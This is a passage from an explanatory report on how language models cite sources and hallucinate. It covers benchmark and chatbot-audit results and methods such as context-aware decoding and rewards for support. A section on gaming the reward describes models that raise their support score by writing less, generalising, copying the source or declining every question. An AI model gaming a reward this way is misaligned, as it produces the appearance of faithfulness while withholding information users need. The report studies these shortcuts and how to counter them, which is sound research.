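- 250 about research, based on the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them little cited and half very well known
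- 250 about medical guidelines, such as those of NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England
- 200 about programming in Python, R, Scala and Elixir

After each answer, another model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, until the conversation has three questions and three answers. The instructions require a citation in the text for every factual claim.

For the first three fields, a judge model extracts cited claims from each answer and checks them one at a time. It searches for the cited source up to five times, stopping when it has enough evidence. It can open web pages and PDFs in full, then works from the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. A claim counts as a hallucination if it has either of two faults:

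- A reference error means that the cited source doesn't exist or that the citation misdescribes it. The rules for legal citations are strict, so a real case with the wrong year fails.
- A content error means that the source doesn't fully support the claim.

One answer correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but described the set as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires answers that don't change over time. A reader would have had to open the paper to notice the error.

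To check the judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims from ten answers about research. The judge matched the students' agreed labels on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions. SAFE, an older method that uses only search excerpts, matched 81.8% of content decisions. In a sample this small, the difference is about seven claims. The labeling took the students around ten hours, so a careful reader would need to do a lot of work to verify such answers.

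Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks them for packages or functions that don't exist, and a single invented package or function fails the whole answer. To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 questions from each of the other fields and checked at most five claims per answer. The table shows the hallucination rates of two models from late 2025, with and without search.

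| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped a great deal in research and medicine. The small increases for GPT-5.2 in law and Claude in programming could easily be due to chance.

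For research questions, the paper also reports reference errors and content errors separately. With search, Claude's reference errors fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, and its content errors fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2's reference errors fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, and its content errors fell from 73.8% to 51.6%.

Many claims have a reference error and are also unsupported, because a nonexistent source can't support anything. Subtracting the reference error rate from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real, correctly described source that doesn't support them.

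| Model, research questions | Reference error | Correct reference, unsupported claim | No error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

For GPT-5.2, search removed most of the faulty references but barely changed the share of claims in the middle column. Readers are least likely to catch the errors in that column, because the link works and the title looks right.

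Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons why content errors persist. The models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model that sees only a title and an abstract may guess at the rest. GPT-5.2 also cited more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, which are easier to read and summarise. Part of Claude's advantage could come from choosing simpler sources. The judge may also contribute, since it can miss support outside the passages it selects from a long paper.

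Errors became more common in later answers in every field except programming. Fan and colleagues think the models build on their own earlier mistakes, and they found that some faulty references reappeared. But for most models, fewer than one in ten of the first answer's faulty references did so, and the highest figure was 20% (34 of 166, for GPT-5.2 without reasoning). The follow-up questions could be another cause. In law, the model playing the user was instructed to be specific and to focus on precedents and principles, and narrower questions may be harder to answer from real sources.

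A separate experiment with 350 short questions compared obscure facts with invented ones. The models were more likely to decline to answer when a painting or paper didn't exist than when it was real but little known. Slight familiarity seems to encourage guessing, much as a partly relevant page did in Rayeed and colleagues' study. Such familiarity might also lead a model to skip a search it needs.

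HalluHard checks only claims that come with a citation. If an answer makes ten claims, cites sources for four and gets those four right, its hallucination rate is zero, even though the reader has no source for the other six. A full audit would also report the share of all claims that a cited source supports, which is 40% here.

### Audits of chatbots in use

Studies of commercial chatbots test the whole system, including the company's own search engine and the way it displays links, so researchers usually can't tell which step failed.

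Early audits found that some links were too general to check an answer against. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* (September 2024) reported on answers about that year's British general election. Perplexity, a search assistant, consistently linked to pages that clearly related to its claims. ChatGPT sometimes gave what the institute called generic sources, which were links to a website with no direct connection to the answer. For example, a link to the BBC's home page would be a real reference but would support almost no specific claim.

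The BBC asked chatbots 100 questions each about the news and had journalists review the answers. According to DIGIT, 51% of the answers had significant problems. Thirteen percent of the quotations that chatbots attributed to BBC articles were altered or didn't appear in the cited article.

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published a much larger study. It involved 22 public media organisations besides the BBC, in 18 countries and 14 languages. Reviewers found significant problems in 45% of answers. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reports that sourcing was the most common problem, and that chatbots often gave links that didn't match the sources they named. Tech Brew breaks down the results by assistant.

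| Assistant | Any significant problem | Problem with sourcing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure, since the other three average 34%. Gemini's 72% also includes answers with no sources, so it doesn't mean that 72% of its links were wrong. The study used the free versions from mid-2025, and companies have since replaced the models in them.

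Some of the errors would have mattered to people making decisions. Perplexity claimed that surrogacy is illegal in the Czech Republic, when no law regulates it. Magesh and colleagues found a similar danger in legal research tools, one of which accurately described a case that the Supreme Court had overruled.

The study that counted citations to state media also covered elections. Forum AI ran the study (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026), putting more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. It judged that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The Star reports that nearly 36% contained a factual error, as did almost 52% of Grok's. More than half of the answers therefore failed only for bias or choice of sources, which depend much more on the reviewers' judgement, so the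 36% is the better guide to how often the answers were false.

For Full Fact's 2026 benchmark, staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and labelled the answers by hand. Repeating the questions reveals errors that come and go. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one day in seven, on average, a single test has an 86% chance of missing the error, while seventy daily tests would almost certainly catch it.

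Full Fact found that chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods around some of the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented old figures or policies as current, and they did not consistently credit claims to sources. The topics included voter ID and support for asylum seekers, where an out-of-date answer could lead someone to miss a vote or a payment. Chatbots do worse when the question concerns a falsehood. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports that they made dozens of major errors in an earlier trial in 2026 that asked them to assess false claims.

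### Whether the model used the page it cites

All these audits compare an answer with a page, but none shows that the model got its answer from that page. The model may have written the sentence from memory and then found a link to go with it. Wallat and colleagues would call that citation unfaithful even if the page supports the claim.

Whether a model searches before or after it answers matters most when what it has learned is wrong. Suppose a model has learned, incorrectly, that the last ferry from Skerra leaves at 19:00. If it reads the timetable before answering, it may correct the time. If it writes "19:00" first and then searches for a page that agrees, it will probably find the old blog. The answer would then be grounded and the citation correct, but the time would still be wrong.

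A researcher who controls the search results can directly test whether the model's answer depends on the cited page by editing the timetable to list 16:45 instead of 17:30, then asking the question again.

| Answer after the change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 16:45, citing the timetable | The model took the time from the page. |
| 17:30, citing the timetable | The time came from memory or another page, and the model attached the link without checking it. |
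| 17:30, without citing the timetable | The time came from elsewhere, but the model checked the page before deciding not to cite it. |
| Both times, with a note that they differ | The model compared the page with something else it knew or had read. |

Jeripity Venkata's experiments on knowledge conflicts worked similarly but didn't examine links. They suggest the result will vary with the instructions and how well known the fact is. A model might take ferry times from the page and capital cities from memory, so a fair test needs both kinds of question.

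Deleting the page is a weaker test, because a model that gives the same answer without the page may still have used it the first time. Adding text can reveal more. The researcher inserts the model's own sentence into an irrelevant page, such as a recipe, and asks again with the timetable still available. If the model now cites the recipe as well, it is probably choosing links by matching words. The company that runs an assistant has a simpler option, which is to check its records of what was in the context when the model wrote the sentence. If neither the page nor an excerpt from it was there, the page can't have been the source.

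In HalluHard's tests without search, the model can't take citations from a page it has just read. On research questions in these tests, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a correct reference for 61.4% of its claims. Fan and colleagues treat a citation as evidence that the model is drawing on the cited document if the source can be found and the quotation is accurate. This is plausible for an exact quotation but less convincing for a paraphrase, because a model could learn a finding from a textbook and cite the original paper.

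Whether the model wrote its answer from the cited page or from memory makes no difference to someone who clicks the link and finds 17:30 on the current timetable. It matters more to the company running the assistant, because if the model writes from memory and adds links later, correcting a page won't reliably correct the answer.

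## Methods that keep answers to their sources

A user can often bring an answer closer to its source with a line or two of instructions. Developers can also change how the model picks each token, train it differently, or check its answers before anyone reads them. These methods take more time or computing, or lose some correct answers, and most of them make an answer less accurate when the source is wrong.

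### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest instruction tells the model to answer only from the document. It adds a few tokens and can work very well on short texts. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, all five models then repeated the document's answer every time. But the model also needs to know what to do when the document has no answer. A fuller prompt might read:

> Copy, word for word, the sentences in the document below that are relevant to the question. Then answer using only those sentences. If they don't answer part of the question, write "not stated" for that part and answer the rest.

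Letting a model answer "not stated" counters the habit of guessing that common tests reward. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured the effect by inserting invented facts into condensed versions of Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* and giving four models 30-question quizzes. One prompt asked for the most logical answer that the text supported. A stricter prompt added instructions to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" when the answer was missing and "Don't make it up."

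| Model | Stated facts found, ordinary prompt | Strict prompt | Missing facts recognised, ordinary prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% | 98.0% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4% | 90.3% | 74.1% | 89.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 78.7% | 78.8% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 86.7% | 91.2% |

The strict prompt barely affected Gemini and Claude, and it helped DeepSeek with almost no downside. GPT-5 mini improved the most at recognising missing facts but overlooked more of the facts that were present. When the text filled its context window of 272,000 tokens, the share of stated facts it found fell from 89% to 72%.

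If a needless refusal counts as much as a fabrication, the strict prompt helps GPT-5 mini overall only when the document lacks the answer to more than about 28% of the questions. With a full context window, the threshold is 50%. Fabrications usually do more harm than needless refusals, which lowers both thresholds. GPT-5 mini also graded the quizzes, although it agreed with a human grader on 59 of 60 sampled answers. All four models were their companies' cheaper ones, so larger models may respond differently.

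Asking a model to quote its sources before answering gives the reader something to check. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a system for answering questions about research papers, prompts the model to extract passages without changing a word and to return an empty list if no passage supports an answer. A model can still misquote. In *RA-MTR* (2025), a study of quotation extraction, Llama 3 was supposed to quote a George Herbert poem but mixed in "Sweet dewdrops", a phrase from elsewhere in the prompt.

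Ordinary software can detect changes to quoted words by searching the document for the exact quotation. This search doesn't show whether the model chose the right passage or whether the answer below the quotation follows from it.

### Changing how the model picks each token

Some models ignore a document supplied in the prompt. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave LLaMA a text saying that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, then asked how many times Argentina had won. LLaMA answered "Two", which was correct when its training data ended.

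Their remedy, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice for each token, once with the document and once without it. The software then adjusts the score of every possible next token:

adjusted score = (1 + *a*) × score with the document − *a* × score without it

The number *a* sets the strength of the adjustment, and *a* = 0 leaves the model unchanged. The table applies the rule to invented scores for the two answers.

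| Answer | Score with document | Score without | Adjusted, *a* = 0 | Adjusted, *a* = 0.5 | Adjusted, *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three (from the document) | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Two (from memory) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.0 |

The document raised the score for "Three" by 2 points and lowered the score for "Two" by half a point, but "Two" started so far ahead that it still won. The rule amplifies both changes. The answers tie at *a* = 0.2, and "Three" wins at any higher value.

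Shi and colleagues used *a* = 0.5 for summaries and *a* = 1 for questions where the document contradicted the model's memory. One of their tests used NQ-Swap, Longpre and colleagues' set of passages with a wrong name swapped in. The share of answers that followed the altered passage rose from 9.6% to 37.7% for LLaMA-30B, but only from 73.0% to 77.1% for FLAN-T5. On the original passages, FLAN-T5's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the model having already seen these questions in training.

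These models date from 2023 or earlier and have at most 30 billion parameters. The commercial models that Jeripity Venkata tested gave the document's answer more than 97% of the time without adjustment, so the method has little left to improve on questions that simple.

#### When the document doesn't help

Exaggerating a document's influence is harmful if the document is on the same topic as the question but doesn't answer it. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives the example of a question about when the United States normalised relations with China. Llama correctly answered 1 January 1979 from memory. When given a passage that mentioned a major announcement in 1978, it answered "1978", both with ordinary decoding and with three context-aware methods. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 also stopped answering some questions correctly when they received passages of this kind.

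Tao and Agrawal's method compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the passage, then chooses between them:

1. If the two sets of probabilities are similar and the model is confident without the passage, the software uses the scores without it.
2. Otherwise, if the model is confident with the passage, the software uses the scores with it.
3. If neither condition holds, the software falls back on a context-aware rule like the one above.

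The third case covers only 1% to 2% of tokens, so the method's effect comes almost entirely from choosing which scores to use. On 900 selected questions, the method beat the context-aware decoders by about 7 to 42 percentage points. However, the model already answered two thirds of these questions correctly and confidently without a passage, and Tao and Agrawal tuned the method on the same set.

In a smaller test without that selection, the new method helped much less. Llama 3.1 8B answered 50% of 100 questions correctly from memory and 29% when given a misleading passage. The new method raised the 29% to 31%.

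Falling back on the model's memory can also make an answer accurate without grounding it in the source. The answer "1 January 1979" is true, but the passage doesn't support it, so someone who needs to know what the passage says should be told "not stated".

#### Boosting words from the source

Context-Fidelity Boosting, which Zhang and colleagues presented in April 2026, adds points to tokens that occur in the source and leaves the rest alone. It has three versions:

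- Static boosting adds the same number of points to every token in the source.
- Context-aware boosting sets that number once per answer. It adds more points if the document greatly changes the model's next-token probabilities.
- Token-aware boosting shares the points out unevenly. A token gets more if the model is attending to it at that moment and if its meaning is close to that of the source as a whole.

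The results below are for Llama 3 8B. AdaCAD is a version of context-aware decoding that adjusts *a* automatically. The figures for summaries are scores from FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, and the figures for questions are the share of answers that match the answer in the document.

| Test | Context-aware decoding | AdaCAD | Static boosting | Context-aware boosting | Token-aware boosting |
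|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM news summaries | 94.6 | 87.7 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 94.3 |
| XSum news summaries | 45.8 | 42.8 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 55.3 |
| Questions, document agrees with memory | 66.8% | 48.4% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.4% |
| Questions, document contradicts memory (NQ-Swap) | 58.5% | 86.5% | 34.9% | 34.9% | 32.4% |

Boosting did better on summaries and on questions where the document and the model's memory agreed. It did far worse when the two conflicted, because it adds points to the document's answer without taking any from the remembered answer. The most elaborate version did not consistently do better than adding a fixed number of points.

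The method also can't directly help with answers that the reader has to infer. The word "Three" doesn't occur in the sentence about Argentina's World Cups, so boosting that sentence's words wouldn't raise its score. Context-aware decoding would still favour "Three", because it measures how the whole document changes each word's score.

Zhang and colleagues tested only three models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Their main results compare boosting with other special decoders but not with ordinary decoding, so they don't show how much a developer would gain by adopting boosting. One competing decoder, COIECD, scored only 1.5% to 6.3% on NQ-Swap, so low that it may not have been working properly in these tests.

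#### Speed and side effects

Running the model twice for each token slows generation. *SFAD* (2026) measured context-aware decoding, AdaCAD and COIECD at 0.52 to 0.82 times normal speed. It proposes using speculative decoding instead, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. This method ran at 2.48 times normal speed and scored 85.2 for support on 200 test items. Boosting also adds little computation, since the static version needs no second run and the context-aware version needs one only at the start.

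Pushing a model to rely on its context can also replace one kind of error with another. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) found that COIECD reduced one type of error by 8.6% on average, but misreadings of the context rose by as much as 12.8%. For example, a model can copy a figure from the document but attach it to the wrong year.

All these methods require the model's scores for possible next tokens, and some also need its attention weights. Companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide enough of this information, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models. The largest model in these studies was Llama 3.1 70B, which Tao and Agrawal used.

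### Training on documents and rewarding support

In supervised training, the model learns from examples of the desired behaviour. Developers can teach it to follow a document over its memory by altering a fact in the document and training the model to give the altered answer. They can also teach it to abstain by removing the evidence and making "not stated" the correct reply.

Answerable and unanswerable training examples need to be carefully matched. If every answerable question comes with a lease and every unanswerable one with a sales report, the model could learn to answer questions about leases and decline questions about sales without checking whether the evidence is there. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) compared this kind of mismatched training with training that pairs each question with both an adequate and an inadequate document. Mismatched training sometimes produced models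 that answered very well but abstained very poorly, or the reverse. Pairing gave the best results in most cases, in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

Removing unsupported examples from the training data helps less than one might expect. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) took BBC articles with one-sentence summaries and discarded the 40% of training examples whose summaries an entailment classifier labeled as unsupported by the article. Human raters judged 31.3% of the resulting model's summaries fully supported, compared with 27.3% without the filtering.

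Reinforcement learning made a much larger difference. The model wrote a summary, the classifier estimated the probability that the article entailed it, and training strengthened whatever earned a high reward:

reward = (1 − *w*) × support + *w* × closeness to the starting model

Support is the logarithm of the classifier's probability. The closeness term penalises the model for moving away from the token probabilities it had before this training, so that it can still write summaries. Three people rated each of 100 summaries per model.

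| Model (11 billion parameters) | Supported | Covers the main point | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Bad examples removed | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, *w* = 0.2 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, *w* = 0.1 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

The two reinforcement-learning models also differed in temperature, so *w* may not explain the whole gap between them.

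The classifier accepted 94.7% of the best model's summaries across the full test set, far more than the human raters did. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, a post he had held but the article didn't mention. The classifier accepted most of the unsupported details that people found, and training can't remove errors that the reward doesn't detect. It may have accepted these details because its own parametric knowledge agreed with some of them.

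#### How a model can game the reward

A model trained for support can raise its reward without reading the source any better, most easily by writing less, because a claim it leaves out can't be judged unsupported. Roit and colleagues saw this in their smallest model, with 220 million parameters, whose summaries shrank to half the length of the originals. The 11-billion-parameter model with *w* = 0.1 also wrote shorter summaries, averaging 17.7 tokens instead of 21.7, but raters found that these covered the main point more often.

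To see what the training changed, Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose classification had changed, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as the suspected offence in a report of two arrests. In 13, it had replaced a specific statement with a broader one, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. Both changes make a summary less likely to contain unsupported claims, but also less informative.

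Copying is another shortcut, because the article always supports a sentence taken from it. It was a minor problem here. The share of summary words that also appeared in the article rose from 69% to 75%, but the copied stretches remained short.

| Shortcut | Why it earns a high reward | What counters it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing very little | Fewer claims can fail | Penalise drift from the starting model, and reward coverage of the necessary facts |
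| Copying long passages | The source always supports its own sentences | Measure the length of copied stretches, and reward answers that address the question |
| Leaving claims uncited | A checker that looks only at citations skips them | Give uncited claims a score of zero |
| Declining every question | A refusal contains no unsupported claim | Give credit only if the model answers with the evidence and declines without it |

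A larger starting model helped too. Roit and colleagues used the same penalty for all model sizes, and summary length changed only slightly in the models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters. Developers still need people to read some of the answers, because a penalty that prevents one shortcut may not prevent another.

#### Rewards for verified claims

Newer methods reward a model for supporting its answer as well as for getting it right. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) trains search agents on a weighted sum of these two rewards. The support reward depends on whether the model's written reasoning follows from the pages it retrieved and whether the final answer appears in that reasoning.

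When the reward is a weighted sum of correctness and support, a model can still gain from an unsupported guess. If a correct answer is worth 0.7 and full support 0.3, a correct guess with no support scores 0.7. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a method for medical questions, gives the accuracy reward only if the retrieved text supports the model's evidence claims, so the same guess would get nothing for being correct. Uncited claims also score zero for support, so the model can't avoid the check by omitting its citations.

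The reward for each step of reasoning can also depend partly on whether the step is supported. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a checker compares each sentence of the reasoning with the context. The method cuts the reasoning off at the first unsupported sentence, and the model tries again from the last supported one. The reward for supported steps that Pham and colleagues tried on their smallest model also improved both answers and support in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

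A developer can also base the reward on a judge model's answers to questions about a response. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), one question is whether the context supports the answer "regardless of whether it seems right or wrong", and another is whether the solution uses only information from the context. The reward depends on the probability the judge assigns to "yes". A judge that followed this wording would reject the remark about the Irish ambassador and reward "November 1969" as the answer to the Harrison question.

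These training studies used small models. The largest with a result reported here, from Roit and colleagues, has 11 billion parameters. A large commercial model that already follows documents closely may gain less from training with a reward, or may find shortcuts that a smaller model doesn't.

### Checking the answer after writing

A developer who can't change the model can still use a system that checks each claim in its answer against the source, then deletes or rewrites those that fail. *Deploying AI for Signal Processing education* (2025) describes a variant in which the system writes an answer from memory, then retrieves evidence and revises whatever conflicts with it.

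The benefit depends on the checker's accuracy. Hobbs and Hinson's combined system caught 77% of unsupported claims and accepted 82% of supported ones. If an answer has 20 claims, two of them unsupported, and the software deletes every claim that this system rejects, it would delete on average about 1.5 unsupported claims and 3.2 supported ones.

| Claims | Before checking | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
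| Supported | 18 | 14.8 |
| Unsupported | 2 | 0.5 |
| Share supported | 90% | 97% |

The answer becomes more reliable, but it loses about three good claims along with one or two bad ones. Deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. If an answer says a drug is safe but adds a warning about pregnancy, a checker that wrongly rejects the warning makes the answer dangerous.

Revising a claim keeps more of the content than deleting it, but the new wording needs another check because the model may introduce a new error. Each round takes more time and computation. A reasonable compromise is to delete or rewrite only the claims that the source clearly contradicts and to mark doubtful ones for the reader.

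Some systems show the source's own words instead of rewriting them. *ACL-Verbatim*, for example, returns only extracted passages. A more secure design numbers the sentences in the document, has the model return the numbers of those to quote, and uses ordinary software to copy the text. The model then can't alter a quotation, although it can still choose an irrelevant sentence or omit one that qualifies what it quotes.

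### What happens when the document is wrong

The table shows the expected effect of each method on a model that is given the Harrison document with the wrong year, 1969, but learned the correct year, 1968, in training.

| Method | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| "Answer only from the document" | The model gives 1969. |
| Context-aware decoding or boosting | The model becomes more likely to give 1969. |
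| Training with a reward for support | The model learns to prefer 1969. |
| Checking and revising | The software changes 1968 to 1969. |
| Showing the exact passage | The reader sees 1969 as the document's statement and can question it. |

The documents in NQ-Swap are false by design, so the published gains on it mean that models gave more false answers. That is the right result for testing whether a model follows its source, but a user who wanted the truth would have been better off without the method that produced the gain.

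Warning the model about bad documents may not be enough. In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) told five open-weight models that the context might be misleading and that they should prefer the factually correct answer. They also tested their own method, Intent-Guided Decoding, which can push a model towards either the document or its own memory. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B on three sets of questions with correct documents and three with wrong ones.

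| Condition | Correct documents | Wrong documents |
|---|---|---|
| Question only, no document | 45% | 82% |
| Document and warning | 86% | 30% |
| Document, warning and Intent-Guided Decoding | 81% | 74% |

The model could correctly answer 82% of the questions in the right-hand column on its own, but a wrong document reduced its accuracy to 30% despite the warning. The three commercial models Jeripity Venkata tested did much better when he told them to use their own knowledge, giving the false answer 6% to 12% of the time. The tests differ in many ways, so this doesn't prove that larger models handle warnings better, but the 14-billion-parameter model's results probably shouldn't be taken as typical of larger models.

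Intent-Guided Decoding runs the model with the user's original prompt, with a prompt to follow the document, and with three versions of a prompt to answer from memory. If the model is much more confident in the remembered answer, and the original prompt doesn't favour the document's answer, the software simply uses the remembered one. In other cases it adjusts each token:

adjusted probability ∝ original probability × (probability from the document / probability from memory)^λ

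A positive λ favours the document, much as context-aware decoding does, and a negative λ favours memory. Its value depends on the user's instruction, how confident the model is under each prompt, and how reliable each source appears. When the document and the memory agree, λ is close to zero.

The same method can therefore serve both a lawyer who wants the date stated in a contract and a fan who wants the correct date. When Jin and colleagues instead told Qwen2.5 14B to answer strictly from the context, their method raised the share of answers that repeated the wrong document from 82% to 90%. The method requires five prompts, compared with one for ordinary decoding, and Jin and colleagues tested it only on short answers and on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

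For a user who wants the truth, the method lowers accuracy by about 5 points when the document is right and raises it by about 44 when the document is wrong. On these figures, it improves overall accuracy only if more than about one document in ten is wrong. The threshold would be higher for obscure subjects, because the model's memory would correct fewer answers. An organisation with well-kept records is probably below this threshold and would do better to follow its documents and correct the mistakes it finds. For a system that reads arbitrary web pages, there may be good reason to let the model's memory override them.
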